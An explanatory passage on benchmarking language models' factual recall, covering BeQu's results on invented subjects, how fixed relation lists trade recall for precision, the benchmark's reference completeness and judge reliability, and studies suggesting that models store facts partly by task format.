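Whether a model gives an answer does not reliably show whether it knows the subject. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. GPT-5.4 produced triples for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Llama's rate was lower for the real subjects in the main test, where it wrote about at most 341 of 500, or 68%.

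### What a fixed list of relations costs

BeQu also directly tests what happens when a model has to use a fixed schema. Giordano and Razniewski gave three models six versions of the prompt. Two of these, the GPTKB prompt and the two-step method of Cohen and colleagues, leave the relations open. In the other four, they asked the model to write in the style of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content. They tested each style with and without a list of allowed relations.

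An earlier round of the experiment, with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shows the pattern for all six prompts. It used a different judge and 500 triples in each direction:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | 53.4% | 27.2% | 0.360 |
| Cohen and colleagues' method | 51.4% | 30.2% | 0.380 |
| Wikidata style, no list | 61.6% | 22.8% | 0.333 |
| Wikidata style, with list | 70.8% | 19.2% | 0.302 |
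| Schema.org style, no list | 56.0% | 22.2% | 0.318 |
| Schema.org style, with list | 77.2% | 14.0% | 0.237 |

Compared with the GPTKB prompt, the Schema.org style alone lowered recall by five points, and adding the list lowered it by another eight. The list also raised precision by 21 points, while the style alone made little difference. For Wikidata, the style and the list each lowered recall by about four points, but with 500 triples, either drop could be due to chance.

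In the main experiment, the Schema.org list gave each of the three models its highest precision. The precision figures in this table come from the paper's earlier scoring, so they are comparable with one another but not with the ranking:

| Model | Precision with list | Recall with list | F1 with list | F1 with GPTKB prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 11.7% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6% | 12.6% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
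| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 6.9% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

An F1 of 0.34 requires a recall of at least 20%, even with perfect precision. The list therefore lowered GPT-5.4's recall by more than two fifths on the same subjects. Llama was an exception. It left fewer subjects blank with the list than with the GPTKB prompt, and its F1 was slightly higher. Its best result, 0.19, still came from Cohen and colleagues' open prompt.

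The number of triples that each model wrote per subject helps explain the loss:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout | Different relations used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | 25.0 | 38.5 | 6.3 | 3,347 |
| Cohen and colleagues' method | 31.4 | 172.3 | 74.1 | 1,521 |
| Wikidata style, no list | 14.4 | 178.2 | 13.0 | 572 |
| Wikidata style, with list | 6.9 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 64 |
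| Schema.org style, no list | 22.1 | 64.2 | 13.2 | 432 |
| Schema.org style, with list | 7.7 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 41 |

With the Schema.org style alone, GPT-5.4 wrote nearly as many triples as with the GPTKB prompt but used about an eighth as many relations. Its precision under the current scoring was about the same, at 71%. The style mostly made its relation names more uniform. When given a list of allowed relations, the model kept to them 98–99% of the time and wrote a third as many triples. If the list has no relation for roofs, the model can't state that the Conner House has a flat roof, and the recall score counts that fact as missed.

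DeepSeek followed the Schema.org list less closely. Only 59% of its relations were on the list, so its results understate the effect of a strictly enforced list. Its very high averages without a list come partly from runaway answers, one of which contained 4,095 triples about a single subject.

The list probably steered the models towards facts that are easier to get right and for a judge to confirm, such as where a building is, so the gain in precision doesn't mean that the list made them more accurate about the same facts.

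Giordano and Razniewski had GPT-5.4 write both lists by asking it for the most important and popular properties in each schema. They say they were not very concerned about the lists' quality or coverage, because they wanted to know whether models would follow them. This limits what the experiment shows about Wikidata, since GPT-5.4 used only 64 relations when given the Wikidata list, a tiny fraction of Wikidata's properties, and a longer list would presumably reduce recall less. LAMA and BEAR use similarly short lists, though, so the experiment's list is closer to a probe's than to Wikidata's full set of properties.

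### How complete the reference is

BeQu measures recall against the facts in a particular set of documents, and a larger set would contain more facts. For 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski extended the search to as many as 200 documents. The first 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. The total was still growing at 200, the search engine's limit.

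Gemini 3 Flash's recall of 34.9% sets limits on its recall for the larger set, using the same formula as for facts missing from a graph. If the model recalled none of the additional facts, its recall would be 0.41 × 34.9% ≈ 14%, and if it recalled all of them, it would be 14% + 59% = 73%. Documents that a search engine ranks lower probably contain more obscure facts, so recall for the larger set is likely to be below 34.9%.

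Errors in the reference have the opposite effect. To check the judge, Giordano and Razniewski submitted the reference triples as if a model had written them. The judge accepted 91.5% of the triples from Wikipedia. When they replaced the objects with wrong ones, it accepted only 2.2%, so it rejects that kind of falsehood well. But it accepted 64.1% of the full reference set, which is mostly from the web. A model that reproduced the entire set would therefore have lower precision than GPT-5.4.

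Giordano and Razniewski blame this mainly on searches that missed the right passage and on web triples that were garbled or off topic. Off-topic triples stay in the denominator of recall, even though a model can't be expected to state them. If all the rejected triples were worthless and Gemini 3 Flash stated none of them, its recall of the rest would be 34.9 ÷ 64.1 ≈ 54%. The real correction is smaller, because some of the rejected triples are true.

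The judge agreed with people on roughly four fifths of cases in a small test. Some of its mistakes came from being too strict. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, and the judge answered "neutral" because the passages mentioned only Kolkata, the city that Rajarhat belongs to. Another model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its length, operator and connections, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line.

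Giordano and Razniewski consider the ranking robust because the same judge scores every model against the same documents. That is reasonable when scores are far apart but less certain when they are close, since one model may give more correct answers that the 20 documents don't cover.

BeQu's subjects still come from Wikipedia and so share its skew, but they are sampled at random, which gives obscure subjects far more weight than they have in most probes. GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for subjects with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, which make up 62% of the benchmark, and 39% for subjects with at least 50, which make up 5%.

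### Whether knowledge depends on the task

Results from asking a model for everything about a subject may not carry over to direct questions. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) argue in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that models store facts partly by task, so a fact can be available to a model for one kind of question but not for another.

They followed two versions of the open model OLMo 3 through training, using 230 facts such as (France, capital, Paris). At each saved stage, they tested every fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats draw on the same stored fact, then a model that can retrieve it in one format should be able to do so in any other format it has mastered:

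stage at which the fact works in this format ≤ the later of (stage at which it works in any other format, stage at which the model can handle this format)

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the fact–format pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3% in the 32-billion one.

That failure rate probably exaggerates the separation. Elhelo and colleagues considered a format mastered once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may have occurred because the model was still learning the format. They also counted a fact as a failure if it transferred one stage late. Multiple choice also requires less knowledge than an open question, and the results fit this last explanation. Facts first learned in a format that requires writing the answer usually transferred well, at rates of 40–94%, compared with 3–42% for most target formats when the first format required only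 choosing or judging.

A second experiment used fully trained models. For each pair of fact and format, a program searched for a small set of components that the model needs for that pair but not for others. In one model, switching off the components for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%, while accuracy in other formats and on other facts fell by at most 8%. This is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because the model could still answer the same question in another format. But the search was designed to find separate components, and finding them does not rule out shared ones. The experiment also covered only well-known facts, all of them triples.

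The way a model learns a fact may be part of the reason. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained small Qwen models on new facts. Accuracy was 26–28 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring when the training repeated the same sentence, but only 3–4 points higher when it used varied restatements, questions and implications. The gap appeared on questions that required the model to apply a fact or combine it with others, so a model that has read a fact in only one form may have trouble using it in other contexts.

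None of the six formats was an open-ended request, so the results don't show how far BeQu's recall would differ from a score on direct questions about the same facts. They suggest another reason why thinking might help. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one format, models that wrote out their reasoning first lost less accuracy than those that answered directly, but they lost more when the components for a different format were switched off. This suggests that reasoning lets a model use what it has stored for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 may have found some of its additional facts this way.
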